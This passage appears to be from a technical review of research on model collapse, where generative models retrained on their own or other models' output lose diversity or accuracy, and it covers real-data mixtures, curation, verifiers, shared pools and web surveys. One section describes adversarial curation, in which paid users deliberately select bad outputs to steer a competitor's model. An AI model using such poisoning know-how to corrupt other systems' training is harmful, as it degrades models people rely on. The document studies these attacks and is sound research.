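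The calculation assumes that synthetic data contain no systematic bias. A bias of b per generation would accumulate and settle at roughly b divided by the weight on real data, or 10b in the last row. The best weight on real data would then be higher, and calculating it requires knowing b.

### Image generators trained on mixtures

The simple loop is stable for any positive share of real data, but proofs that cover neural networks need stronger conditions. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) studies models retrained on a fixed real dataset plus λ synthetic items per real item, so the real share is 1/(1 + λ).

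They first assume unlimited data, so that the only remaining error is that the model family can't represent the real distribution exactly. The best model in the family is then a fixed point for every λ. A model trained on a mixture of real data and the best model's output has no reason to change. Their first theorem gives a condition under which the fixed point is also stable:

λ × (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

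Here ε is the distance between the best model and the real distribution, L measures how sharply the curvature of the loss varies between data points, and α is the minimum curvature around the best model. If the model family is perfect, ε is zero and the condition becomes λ < 1/2, which means more than two thirds real data. If Lε/α equals 1, the real share has to exceed 80%. The loop must also start close to the fixed point. A second theorem extends the result to finite data, where the models stay near the fixed point.

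The two-thirds threshold is sufficient for stability but may not be necessary, as Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge. If λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data, a deviation in the average of a bell curve is multiplied by λ/(1 + λ) each generation, which is below 1 for any finite λ. The theorem's upper bound on this factor is λ/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.25 the true factor is 1/5 and the bound is 1/3. At λ = 0.5, the two-thirds threshold, the true factor is 1/3 but the bound reaches 1.

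The team tested the theory on CIFAR-10 and on 70,000 small face photographs from FFHQ. Each generation started from the previous one's weights and trained on the same number of images, whatever the mixture. EDM, a diffusion model, was stable on CIFAR-10 for every mixture up to half synthetic data. On the faces it was stable only when λ, the ratio of synthetic to real images, was below 0.5. At λ = 1, FID tended to rise, though the generated faces still looked similar to those from retraining on real data alone. Every chain trained only on synthetic data diverged.

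The face result is consistent with a threshold, but a loop without one would produce it too. As a loop approaches a distant fixed point, its error rises for many generations, and a short experiment can't distinguish this from divergence. The models also didn't simply lose diversity. With EDM, precision (a measure of quality) fell and recall (a measure of diversity) rose over the generations for every mixture, while a flow-based model on CIFAR-10 showed the opposite trend.

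Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that stability requires new real data in each generation, whereas Bertrand and colleagues conclude that a fixed real dataset can be enough if the first model is good and the real share is large. The two teams again define success differently. The fixed dataset stops the deviation from growing, but it can't improve on what the first model learned about the real distribution.

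### Small shares of synthetic data and scaling laws

Other research treats collapse as a change in scaling laws, and studies whether adding data still improves a model when part of the data is synthetic. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe several such changes, including a loss of scaling, a shift that depends on the number of generations, and the "un-learning" of skills. They tested their theory with a transformer trained on arithmetic and with text from Llama 2.

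*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that in linear regression, if synthetic data make up a fixed share of the training set and differ from real data by a fixed amount, they add an error that more data can't remove. The error vanishes only if the synthetic share goes to zero.

A regression with a single weight illustrates the reason. Suppose the true weight is 2 and the synthetic answers come from a model with a weight of 2.3. If 1% of the examples are synthetic, the fit converges to 2.003 as the dataset grows, which leaves a squared error of 0.000009. With a noise variance of 1, the fit also has a random squared error of one divided by the number of examples. At 1,000 examples, this random error is more than a hundred times larger than the error from the synthetic data, so the synthetic data hardly matter. At a million examples, the error from the synthetic data is nine times larger than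 the random error. With 10% synthetic data, the two errors are equal at only about 1,100 examples. A small synthetic share therefore does visible harm only when real data are plentiful.

In this example, the added error is proportional to the square of the synthetic share. *Strong Model Collapse* shows that when the model has many more weights than examples, the added error is roughly proportional to the share itself, so small shares do relatively more harm.

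Researchers disagree about how much this matters for large language models. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), earlier experiments with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 found harm from a synthetic share of as little as 1%. In the paper's own large pretraining runs, which used one round of synthetic data, mixing natural text with synthetic rephrasings of existing documents caused no degradation, but synthetic text in the style of textbooks produced patterns typical of collapse. The regression result suggests an explanation, since the outcome there depends on how much the synthetic data differ from the real data. A rephrased document keeps most of its human source, while a model-written textbook passage depends more on the model.

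### Mixing real and synthetic examples for Gemma 2

Kazdan and colleagues measured the effects of the number and the share of real examples separately. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on HelpSteer2, had it generate 100,000 completions, and kept the 55,000 that were no longer than 512 tokens. They then trained new copies of Gemma on many combinations of real and synthetic examples and measured test loss on real data.

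The number of real examples alone explained 59% of the variance in test loss, and their share of the training data alone explained 34%. Each significantly improved the prediction when added to the other. Both also matter in the idealised loop, but this experiment covered only one round of synthetic data, so it can't show where a loop would settle.

With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding a small amount of synthetic data lowered test loss, and the best amount was also around 1,024 examples. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always raised the loss, and a purely real dataset did better than a mixed one containing ten times as many real examples.

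The boundary is only approximate, since the next dataset size plotted was 4,096 real examples. It also depends on the source of the synthetic data. The generating model appears to have learned from the full HelpSteer2 dataset, so its output carried information from thousands of real examples that the small training sets lacked. A model trained on only 500 examples might not benefit as much from its own output. The pattern still agrees with the regression example, in which random error outweighs the flaws of synthetic data in small datasets but not in large ones.

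### How one real point can be enough and 1% synthetic data too much

The claims that one real data point per generation prevents collapse and that 1% synthetic data causes it are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Jangjoo and colleagues examine whether an endless loop loses all its diversity, while *Strong Model Collapse* examines whether a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data keeps improving with more data, as it would with real data alone.

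Suppose a loop for learning heights trains on one new real height and a million synthetic ones in each generation. It never reaches the state in which everyone has the same height, so it avoids collapse in the first sense, but its average is typically off by 5 cm. A second loop trains on 99% real data and 1% synthetic data with a fixed flaw of 1 cm. Its average is off by 0.01 cm, which more data cannot correct, so it has collapsed in the second sense, even though it is the better model by any practical standard.

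The remaining difference is that *Strong Model Collapse* keeps the flaw in its synthetic data fixed as the dataset grows. In a loop that keeps receiving real data, later models can improve, and their synthetic data then improve too.

### New real data in an unsorted pile

In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) analyse a loop in which each generation adds a batch of new real data and output from the latest model to a growing dataset. Real data make up a constant share γ of every batch. The next model trains on the whole dataset, with no labels showing which items are real.

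The model provably converges to the real distribution, at a speed that depends on the share of real data, γ, and on p, the rate at which the learning method would converge on purely real data. For many simple estimates, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so p is 1/2. After t generations, the distance from the truth is at most proportional to the larger of t^(−p) and t^(−γ), apart from a logarithmic factor when p and γ are equal. The synthetic data therefore don't slow the rate when γ is above p, but γ sets the guaranteed rate when it is below p.

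Turgeman and Tirer found the same transition in their bell-curve loop, where the error of the average has an exact rate. Let N be the total number of items in the pile:

| Real share of each batch | Squared error falls in proportion to | Growth of the pile needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 1/N | 2 times |
| 25% | 1/N^0.5 | 4 times |
| 10% | 1/N^0.2 | 32 times |
| 1% | 1/N^0.02 | 10^15 times |

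The loop is guaranteed to converge to the truth for every positive share of real data, but with 1% real data this convergence is of no practical use. The error can also rise before it falls. In a loop that starts with 20 real samples and adds ten items per generation, the squared error first rises by 25% if 10% of each batch is real, and by 62% if 1% is real. Someone who stopped the experiment early would therefore report that the model was deteriorating.

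The real share can also shrink over time, provided it shrinks slowly enough. A share of 1/ln(t + 2) in generation t is enough, while 1/√t is not. The logarithmic share is still about 14% in generation 1,000 and 7% in generation one million. The theorem's "vanishing real data" is therefore much milder than a web on which human text becomes negligible within a few years.

Separating real items from synthetic ones would help most when real items are a minority. Turgeman and Tirer calculate that with a million items, 90% to 95% of them synthetic, perfect detection would increase the effective sample size about a thousandfold. At 90%, the mixed dataset contains about 100,000 real items, but its average is only as accurate as the average of about 100 real items. When synthetic items are the minority, the gain stays bounded however large the dataset becomes.

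They also trained a diffusion model repeatedly on CIFAR-10. With any positive share of real images, FID stayed better than its starting value, and more real images gave a better FID. With no new real images, FID never improved, but it didn't grow without limit. When most of each batch was synthetic, FID eventually stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict. They suggest their simple training setup may be the reason.

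A persistent bias would also produce a plateau. Both theories assume that the learner reproduces its training distribution more exactly as the data grow, and that samples come faithfully from the model. Decoding at a low temperature breaks the second assumption. If each model adds a bias b, an accumulating loop with a real share γ in each batch has a fixed point at b/γ, the same as the loop without accumulation, but takes much longer to reach it.

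Even the first assumption is more demanding than it sounds, because the learner must learn well from both real data and the slightly wrong distributions that the loop produces. *When Models Don't Collapse* constructs artificial cases in which maximum likelihood would recover the true distribution from real data, yet an accumulating loop collapses arbitrarily fast. Wang and colleagues address this by requiring the same convergence rate across a whole class of distributions, including mixtures of them.

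The real data may also be unrepresentative. Wang and colleagues show that if every batch of real data has the same bias, the loop converges to the biased distribution. If later batches become more representative, the effect of the early bias fades. Real data pull the loop towards their own distribution, so a corpus that overrepresents some groups will keep pulling it towards that imbalance.

### When a wrong answer outvotes the real data

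The estimated average of a bell curve shifts gradually with every real item, but a classifier has to choose one answer. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) shows that having to choose can prevent recovery altogether under empirical risk minimisation, the standard approach of picking the model with the fewest errors on the training set.

In their example, each dataset holds n items, and one rare kind of item appears with probability 1/n. The first dataset has about a 37% chance of missing it. If it does, the first model has to guess the rare item's label and may get it wrong. In each later generation, new items are labeled either by the previous model or from reality, and all items stay in the training data. As long as wrong labels for the rare item outnumber correct ones, the model with the fewest errors on the accumulated data repeats the wrong label.

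The number of wrong labels minus the number of correct labels rises by one with every synthetic label and falls by one with every real label. If more than half the labels are synthetic, this difference tends to grow and may never return to zero. With 90% synthetic labels, a difference that starts at zero has an 80% chance of staying positive forever. Amin and colleagues prove that the average error then never falls below about 1/(10n). For n = 1,000 that is only 0.01%, so average test loss would hardly reveal it, but it consists of one rare case that some chains get wrong permanently.

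Here the loop has two stable fixed points, one right and one wrong, and the first dataset can determine which one it reaches. Generative models may have the same problem when decoding always picks the most likely option. In the earlier example of sentences that end in "rain" (60%) or "snow" (40%), beam search writes only the more common ending. With 10% real data, the training text settles at 96% "rain". But if "snow" ever becomes the more common ending by accident, the text settles at 94% "snow", and real data would have to make up more than five sixths of it to restore "rain". Faithful sampling avoids this problem because the synthetic data keep the model's proportions, and the real data shift them a little each generation.

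Amin and colleagues prove that the ordinary method for estimating averages always converges if some of the data are real, with the same transition at one half. But when nearly all new data are synthetic, giving more weight to the first, purely real dataset produces a smaller error.

They also show that other learning methods can overcome the classification problem for any synthetic share below 100%. The simpler method occasionally releases a model that labels items at random. That model's errors favour neither answer, so the real labels stand out on average. The drawback is that developers would sometimes have to release a useless model.

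The second method uses disagreements. If an item's label differs from the one the previous model would have given, the label must come from reality. The learner collects these cases to find where the previous model is wrong, and the error falls roughly with the square root of the amount of data. The method requires access to the previous model and knowledge of the synthetic share, which developers could estimate. It also assumes that all the synthetic labels come from that one model.

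## Loops in which outputs are selected or come from several models

In the loops described so far, the generated training data was a random sample of output from the model's own predecessors. Developers often generate more than they need and keep only the outputs that a person, a scoring model or a program approves. This selection shifts later models toward the kinds of output that get approved, even when samples are unlimited and every model learns its training data perfectly. Training data can also contain output from several models, so errors and preferences can pass from one model to another.

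### Keeping one sample out of K

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, took their setup from image generators such as Midjourney. Midjourney shows the user four versions of a picture, and the user picks one to enlarge. The dataset JourneyDB consists of such enlarged pictures. In the model of Ferbach and colleagues, one generation works like this:

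1. The current model draws K samples independently.
2. A user keeps one of them. Every possible sample x has a reward r(x), a number that expresses how much users like it, and the user picks each sample with a probability proportional to e^r(x).
3. After a large number of such choices, the next model trains on the samples that users kept.

Suppose an image generator draws cats, 10% of them ginger and the rest black. Users prefer ginger cats, with e^r equal to 2 for ginger and 1 for black. If K is 2, both cats are ginger in 1% of pairs, and the pair is mixed in 18%. Users pick the ginger cat from two thirds of the mixed pairs, so ginger cats make up 1% + 12% = 13% of the next training set. In general, if p is the current share of ginger cats, the next share is

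p + p(1 − p)/3

The added term is positive as long as both colours exist, so the ginger share rises in every generation. It rises faster if users choose from more samples:

| Generations of curation | No choice (K = 1) | K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 13% | 15% | 18% |
| 5 | 10% | 34% | 57% | 78% |
| 10 | 10% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 10% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

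With K = 1 the user has no choice, so the loop is the ordinary replace regime, in which only sampling drift would change the share.

### What repeated curation converges to

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each generation by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (highest possible e^r)

In the cat example, the first generation has an average reward of 1.1 and a variance of 0.09. The average is guaranteed to rise by at least 0.0225, and it actually rises by 0.03. The average rises faster when the outputs differ more in reward, because there is more to select from. Over many generations, the average approaches the highest reward the first model could reach, and the variance goes to zero.

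The loop therefore has a fixed point only where all outputs have the same reward. If the first model gives some probability to outputs with the highest reward, the loop converges to the first model restricted to those outputs, with their relative frequencies unchanged. If 30% of the ginger cats were asleep at the start, 30% of them will be asleep at the end. The loop removes all variety that affects the reward and, at least with unlimited samples, keeps the rest. The real share of ginger cats doesn't affect the result. The loop converges to what users prefer, even though each model is trained only to fit its data.

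For very large K, the probability of an output after t generations is proportional to its original probability times e^(t × r), where r is its reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for tuning language models to people's preferences, leads to the same formula. It maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, and t generations of curation are equivalent to one round of RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/t. The developers of the curated loop don't need to know the reward function, because the users' choices already reflect it.

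With finite samples, a preferred output can still be lost by chance while it is rare, and selection can't bring it back once the model has stopped producing it. In the word-table loop without selection, a word that occurs once in a long text almost always vanishes eventually. If users prefer it two to one, it still vanishes in about 55% of runs with K = 2 and in about 20% with very large K.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with a flow-based image generator. In each of ten generations, it produced 50,000 images, and a simulated user kept 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. This reward isn't tied to a particular class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes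 than others, and the class shares drifted further apart. Filtering for quality can therefore unintentionally change the mix of content a model produces.

Low-temperature decoding has the same mathematical form as curation with very large K, where the reward is proportional to the logarithm of the probability the model gives the output. This reward therefore changes as the model changes.

Human preferences may also change in response to a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) shows that when the model and preferences change together, this alters where the loop can settle. It identifies amplified bias as the main risk when preferences are fixed, and preference drift and diversity collapse as the risks when they change. It also proposes an algorithm that chooses reference data and their weight in the mixture so that the loop settles near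 a desired point.

### Curated and real data together

Real data pull the loop back towards the real distribution, as they do without curation. Under curation, however, the real distribution is no longer a fixed point. In the cat example with K = 2, the ginger share settles where the users' preference and the pull of the real data balance:

| Real share of each training set | Final share of ginger cats (10% in the real data) |
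|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 50% | 14% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove that when models train on a mixture of real and curated data, the average of e^r, where r is the reward, stays above its value in the real data, so some effect of curation always remains. They also prove that the distance from the real distribution stays below a fixed limit if real data make up more than (K − 1)/K of each training set, where K is the number of outputs from which each curated one is chosen. This threshold is half for K = 2 and three quarters for K = 4. In their CIFAR-10 run with two real images for every curated one, the classes stayed about equally common, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

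For loops without curation, the paper also relaxes the earlier requirement of two-thirds real data. The loop can be stable with any positive share of real data if the model family can represent the real distribution closely enough.

### Curators who work against the users

The reward in these theorems represents the preferences of whoever selects the outputs. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to choose bad outputs on a competitor's platform. A share φ of the choices then follows a different reward from that of genuine users.

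Whether the genuine users' reward still rises depends on a covariance, which is positive if the outputs that malicious users favour also tend to be ones that genuine users like. The reward is guaranteed to rise if the covariance is positive, but may fall or oscillate if it is negative. In the cat example, suppose that malicious users pick the black cat from every mixed pair, while genuine users still pick the ginger one two thirds of the time. The ginger share then rises only if (1 − φ)/3 is greater than φ, so malicious users must make up less than a quarter of the total. If they preferred black cats only as strongly as genuine users prefer ginger ones, they would need a majority to reverse the trend.

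Wei and Zhang repeatedly trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10. They simulated users who ranked the ten classes in a fixed order, and in each generation they kept 25,000 of 50,000 generated images. With unaltered preference labels, the model produced more and more images of the favourite class. When they reversed a deliberately chosen 20% of the labels, the model ended up producing mostly classes near the bottom of the ranking, and the average reward fell steadily. When they reversed a random 20%, the reward rose slightly at first and then fluctuated, and outcomes varied widely between runs.

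Image quality didn't fall noticeably, so someone looking for signs of model collapse could have missed the change. Adding real data moved the class shares closer to CIFAR-10's but not towards the users' favourites, because real data contain no information about what users prefer.

These experiments assume the attacker knows what share of the reversed choices will reach the training set. Wei and Zhang acknowledge that a real attacker may not know this. The theory also assumes each model fits its training data as well as possible.

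### Verifiers that reject wrong answers

A verifier checks individual outputs and rejects those it classifies as wrong. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, first tested whether a model's output contains enough good answers for this to help. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task whose answers a program can check. With beam search, the model produced 50 candidate answers per question. Its top-ranked candidate was within 1% of the truth for 19.2% of the questions, but at least one of the 50 was that close for 60.4%, so the model often produced a good answer but ranked a worse one first.

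Their main theorem covers a simple classifier that learns from questions with generated yes-or-no answers. Let p be the share of wrong answers, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a correct answer, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. There is a breakdown point at

p\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, the classifier learns the best possible rule if p is below p\* and the exact opposite if p is above it. Which rule it learns therefore depends on whether most of the answers that pass the verifier are correct. Without a verifier, φ and ψ are both 1, and the breakdown point p\* is 50%. A verifier that keeps 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones raises it to 75%. If 60 of 100 answers are wrong, this verifier keeps 36 correct and 18 wrong ones, so most of the remaining answers are correct.

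The verifier can therefore be quite unreliable, as long as it rejects wrong answers often enough compared with correct ones. Feng and colleagues also tested this on the eigenvalue task and on news summaries from Llama 2. Models trained on unselected output did worse than the model that generated it, even with more data, but they could do better than that model when an imperfect verifier selected the output. A more capable model wasn't always the better verifier, since selection by Llama 3 gave worse results than Llama 2's selection of its own summaries. Estimates of p\* correlated closely with final performance.

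These results come from a single round of generated data. They show that a verifier can prevent the immediate loss, but not where a loop would settle if the model trained on verified data generated the next dataset.

### Where verified loops settle

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study the verification of synthetic data in linear regression. Their verifier has its own estimate of the regression weights, which they call its knowledge centre, and accepts an answer if it lies within some tolerance of the value those weights predict. The verifier outputs only yes or no, and the next model trains on the accepted answers.

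The filter works by rejecting more answers on one side than on the other. Suppose a model has a single weight of 2.3, its answers scatter around 2.3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier's centre is 1.9. The verifier accepts answers within 2 of its centre, so it rejects anything above 3.9 or below −0.1. More of the model's answers lie above the upper limit than below the lower one, so the accepted answers average slightly less, about 2.21. With unlimited samples, each generation moves the weight roughly a quarter of the remaining distance to 1.9.

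If the true weight is 2.0, the model's error shrinks from 0.3 to about 0.01 in five generations. The weight then passes the true value and settles at 1.9, with an error of 0.1. A researcher who stopped after five generations would report a nearly perfect model. The final model is still better than the first, because the verifier is closer to the truth than the original data were.

Yi and colleagues prove that the same happens in any number of dimensions. If the number of accepted samples grows without limit, the loop converges to the verifier's knowledge centre from any starting point. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the point the loop converges to. The loop reaches the truth only if the verifier has no bias. Without a verifier, more samples can stop the drift but can't improve the model.

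Using a verifier to reject answers for one generation reduces the random error that the first model inherited from its small dataset, but adds the verifier's bias. This helps when the first model had little real data and the verifier is fairly accurate, and does harm when the verifier's bias is larger than the error that rejection removes.

The team then tested the idea on VAEs trained on MNIST, starting with one trained on only 500 real images. A verifier network, trained to distinguish real digits from generated ones, kept the most realistic 10% of the generated images for each digit. After 40 generations, the best chain had an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a VAE trained directly on all 60,000 real images. Without verification, quality deteriorated severely.

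The strongest verifier was trained on the 60,000 real images, and weaker verifiers, trained on fewer real images, led to early plateaus or deterioration. The chain presumably gained its additional information from the verifier's training data rather than from its own output, and received it only through accept-or-reject decisions. The verifier is therefore another way for real data to enter the loop.

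The same applies to their language experiment, in which SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, summarised news articles for 15 generations. Selection kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with the human-written reference summaries. Scores on new articles rose and then levelled off, while an unfiltered chain's scores fluctuated around their starting value. A selector that compares every output with a human answer is much stronger than one that only checks whether an answer looks right or a program compiles.

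Results also depend on how much data each generation adds. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained repeatedly on their own reward-filtered output improved at first and then got worse if every generation used the same amount of data. When the amount grew, the results mostly kept improving, though some declined after very extensive fine-tuning. This agrees with the regression theory, in which random error vanishes only if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. But a biased reward model would also produce an improvement followed by a decline, so the pattern alone doesn't identify the cause.

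### Models that train on a shared pool

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, study several developers who each have private real data and share some public real data. In every generation, all the models add output to a common pool. Each developer then retrains on a mixture of the original real data and the pool, without knowing which model produced which item.

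Even when models only estimate an average, a loop with several models behaves differently from a loop with one. Suppose two teams each measure the heights of 100 different adults, with a standard deviation of 7 cm, so that each team's average is typically off by 0.7 cm. In every later generation, each team's model gives half the weight to the team's own measurements and half to a pool produced equally by both models. If the pool is large enough to ignore sampling noise, each model settles at three quarters of its own team's average plus one quarter of the other's. The typical error falls to about 0.55 cm, and to 0.40 cm with ten teams. A single team that reused its own output in this way would stay at 0.7 cm, because its model's output adds no information to its data.

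The models also become more alike, and in the two-team case the original difference between them halves. Vu and colleagues report both effects in their theory and in experiments with language models. Training on other models' output can expose a model to concepts missing from its own data, but it also makes the models' performance on shared tasks more uniform. In the height example, pooling helps only because the teams measured different people. If both had measured the same 100 adults, their averages would have been identical and the pool would have added nothing.

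### Who learns from whom

In the shared pool, each model learns from every other. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) allow any pattern of learning between models in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* They draw the pattern as a network, with an arrow from each source of data to every model that trains on it. A source is stable if no arrows lead into it. It may be real data, or a model that trained once on real data and never changed afterwards. Wu and colleagues define a model as collapsed if its error becomes much larger than that of a model trained on the same number of real examples.

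They prove that a model collapses if it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model that no stable source can reach. Their example has six members, relabelled here with letters:

| Member | Trains on data from | Collapses? |
|---|---|---|
| A | nothing (stable source) | no |
| B | nothing (stable source) | no |
| C | A and B | no |
| D | only itself | yes |
| E | B and D | yes |
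| F | only C | no |

F never trains on real data, but it doesn't collapse. C's errors stay bounded because C learns from A and B in every generation, so F's errors stay bounded too. E collapses even though B supplies it with good data in every generation. D is a replace loop, so its error grows without limit. If half of E's training data come from D, about half of D's error passes to E in each generation, so E's error also grows without limit.

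This seems to conflict with the finding that any constant share of real data gives a loop a fixed point, but that finding was for a model that mixed real data with its own output, so the real data also limited the errors in the synthetic part. Here, B's data never reach D. If D also trained on some of E's output, B's data would influence D through E, and neither model would collapse.

The theorem covers linear regression with finite samples and a wider class of statistical models in the limit of large samples. It concerns random error, and a stable source can still be inaccurate. If A and B were models that had stopped changing after learning from small datasets, C and F would permanently inherit the mistakes of A and B, as later models do in the accumulate regime.

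### When curation lowers the users' reward

When a single model trains on its own output, more curation moves it further towards the curators' preferences. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) show in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that this can fail when two models train on each other's output. Each model's training set contains real data, unselected synthetic data and curated data, and some of the synthetic data come from the other model. If the share of real data is high enough for both models, the pair converges to a single stable point. Zhang, Wei and Zhang calculate how that point moves if one model receives more curated data.

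Curation may change several features of the output at once, and the other model may turn a change in one feature into a change in another. Suppose one model writes captions, another draws images from them, and the caption model learns from captions of those images. Curators favour accurate captions, which happen to be shorter. Without the image model, curation would raise accuracy by 1 point and lower length by 1 point. But the image model draws worse images from shorter captions, which makes the caption model less accurate. If each lost point of length lowers accuracy by 1.5 points in this way, the loop settles at an accuracy 0.5 points below where it started, even though the curators always chose accurate captions.

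The effect of curation also changes sign in a similar example in one of the paper's captions. With the numbers given there, however, the two models would never reach the point for which the effect is calculated, because a small deviation in one direction grows by about 64% with each full exchange between them. Reversal is still possible in stable loops, such as the simple one above. In the paper's simulations with bell curves, more curation for one model improved that model but lowered the second model's reward when the two were strongly linked.

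The team also trained two diffusion models on CIFAR-10, one curated for warm colours and one for cool colours. Real and curated images each made up half of the training data at first. The team then added 2,000 curated images per generation for the warm model, raising the curated share to 60%. This increased the warm model's reward in the four settings where at most 30% of its synthetic images came from the cool model. In another setting, where the cool model supplied a larger share of those images, the extra curation lowered the warm model's reward. When both models depended heavily on each other, both rewards stayed low and extra curation made little difference.

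Adding the curated images also cut the share of real images from 50% to 40%. The share fell in every setting, so this drop doesn't explain why the extra images helped in some and did harm in another. The opposed preferences probably made the harm more likely, since images that suit one model's users don't suit the other's.

Two models can also influence each other without visibly changing their scores on the tests their developers use. In an extreme case, the team fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one to summarise long articles and one to paraphrase short texts, and trained each only on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but each model's score improved on the kind of text that the other normally handles.

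## How closely the experiments match real training corpora

Large language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, one very long training run on text that comes mainly from the web. Repeating such a run ten times as an experiment would be far too expensive, so researchers have to use much smaller loops to predict what generated web text will do to later models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, the position paper that counted eight definitions of collapse, list five conditions that experiments should match as closely as possible:

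1. Developers use more computing power each time. Meta trained Llama 1 on about 2,000 graphics processors, Llama 2 on 4,000 and Llama 3 on 16,000.
2. They also use more data: 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1, 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3.
3. The data improve, because developers filter them better and newer models write better text.
4. Synthetic data accumulate next to real data, which stay available.
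5. The real share of all available data falls, though perhaps not to zero.

### Where small loops differ from pretraining

Few of the loops described so far meet more than one or two of these conditions. They also differ from pretraining in ways the list does not cover.

| | Laboratory loops | Pretraining on web data | Likely effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 470 million tokens in the TinyStories chains | 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 | Much less sampling drift |
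| Generations | Usually 5 to 10 for neural networks | Overlapping releases, with text from many models online at once | Unclear |
| Earlier data | Often deleted | Mostly still online or in archives | Less collapse |
| New human text | Usually none | Some in every crawl | Less collapse |
| Filtering | Usually none | Filters for language, quality and duplicates | Depends on what the filters favour |
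| Prompts | None, or openings from a fixed dataset | Users write the prompts and edit the results | More real information, but also curation |
| Source of synthetic text | One predecessor | Models from many developers | Errors spread but partly average out |

The last row offers only limited reassurance, because developers who all train on the same web archives have largely the same data. Pooling helped the teams measuring heights only because they had measured different people.

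Some chains also start each generation from the previous model's weights, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no frontier model trained this way. Damage could build up in the weights of the code models and the biography chains, so their steep losses probably overstate the losses from pretraining from scratch. The stability theorem of Bertrand and colleagues is reassuring, but it has the same limitation because it assumes that each model starts close to its predecessor.

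Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that total collapse is too slow to matter, because the time the word-table loop takes to reach it is proportional to the size of the dataset. They conclude that with about a quadrillion tokens of public human text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing that collapse had begun. (Their formula also multiplies by the entropy of the original text. The entropy factor can't be right for a large vocabulary, because the expected time never exceeds about twice the number of words drawn, but the conclusion holds without it.) The argument covers only the final stage of sampling drift. Rare words disappear much sooner, and a bias from decoding acts just as fast regardless of the dataset's size.

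### Reassurance and its critics

Schaeffer and colleagues weighted published results by their own judgement of how realistic the experiments were. They conclude that test loss will not rise catastrophically or without limit. They expect models to lose rare data and some whole clusters of real data, and minority groups to bear much of the harm, but they cannot say how much will be lost or how quickly. They also think scaling laws may change. Their forecast for test loss depends heavily on accumulation, and the bounds for accumulation hold for random errors but not for errors that repeat in every generation.

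Shumailov and colleagues are more worried. They argue in *Nature* that developers need lasting access to data that no model produced, and that nobody knows how to track generated text across the web at scale. They think companies that collected their data before generated text became common have an advantage, and they expect records of genuine human interactions with AI systems to become more valuable.

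In response to the proposal to set real data aside, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the leading laboratories already have such data. This gives those laboratories a first-mover advantage over newcomers, though public archives reduce it. Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, has stored snapshots of the web since 2008, so anyone can download text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This older text doesn't include human writing about anything that has happened since, or the private conversations that companies collect from their users.

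The proof that even a small, fixed share of synthetic data can stop further improvement also supports the more pessimistic view. Xie and Hu add in their review that larger models are more prone to collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible afterward, but a developer who still has the old corpus can train a new model on it. A more realistic worry is that the developer would not notice the damage, because it affects rare cases first.

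### How much of the web is machine-written

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. They scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (generated) with Open Pangram, a language model fine-tuned to recognise generated text, and counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. Only 10% to 15% of the pages carried a publication date, so the figure for newer pages comes from an unrepresentative part of the web.

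*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive but covered all languages, with 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots. The study excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and corrected its estimates for the detectors' errors.

Two other surveys looked only at new pages. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) reports a test by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, of 900,000 English pages that its crawler first found in April 2025. Ahrefs used its own detector, which it was about to sell, and published no error rates. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports the other survey, in which Graphite ran the Surfer detector on 65,000 web addresses from Common Crawl.

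| Survey | Pages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, all ages, July 2026 | 10% show significant signs of AI writing |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, all ages, August 2026 | 24% contain generated or AI-edited text |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, all ages, August 2026 | 33% |
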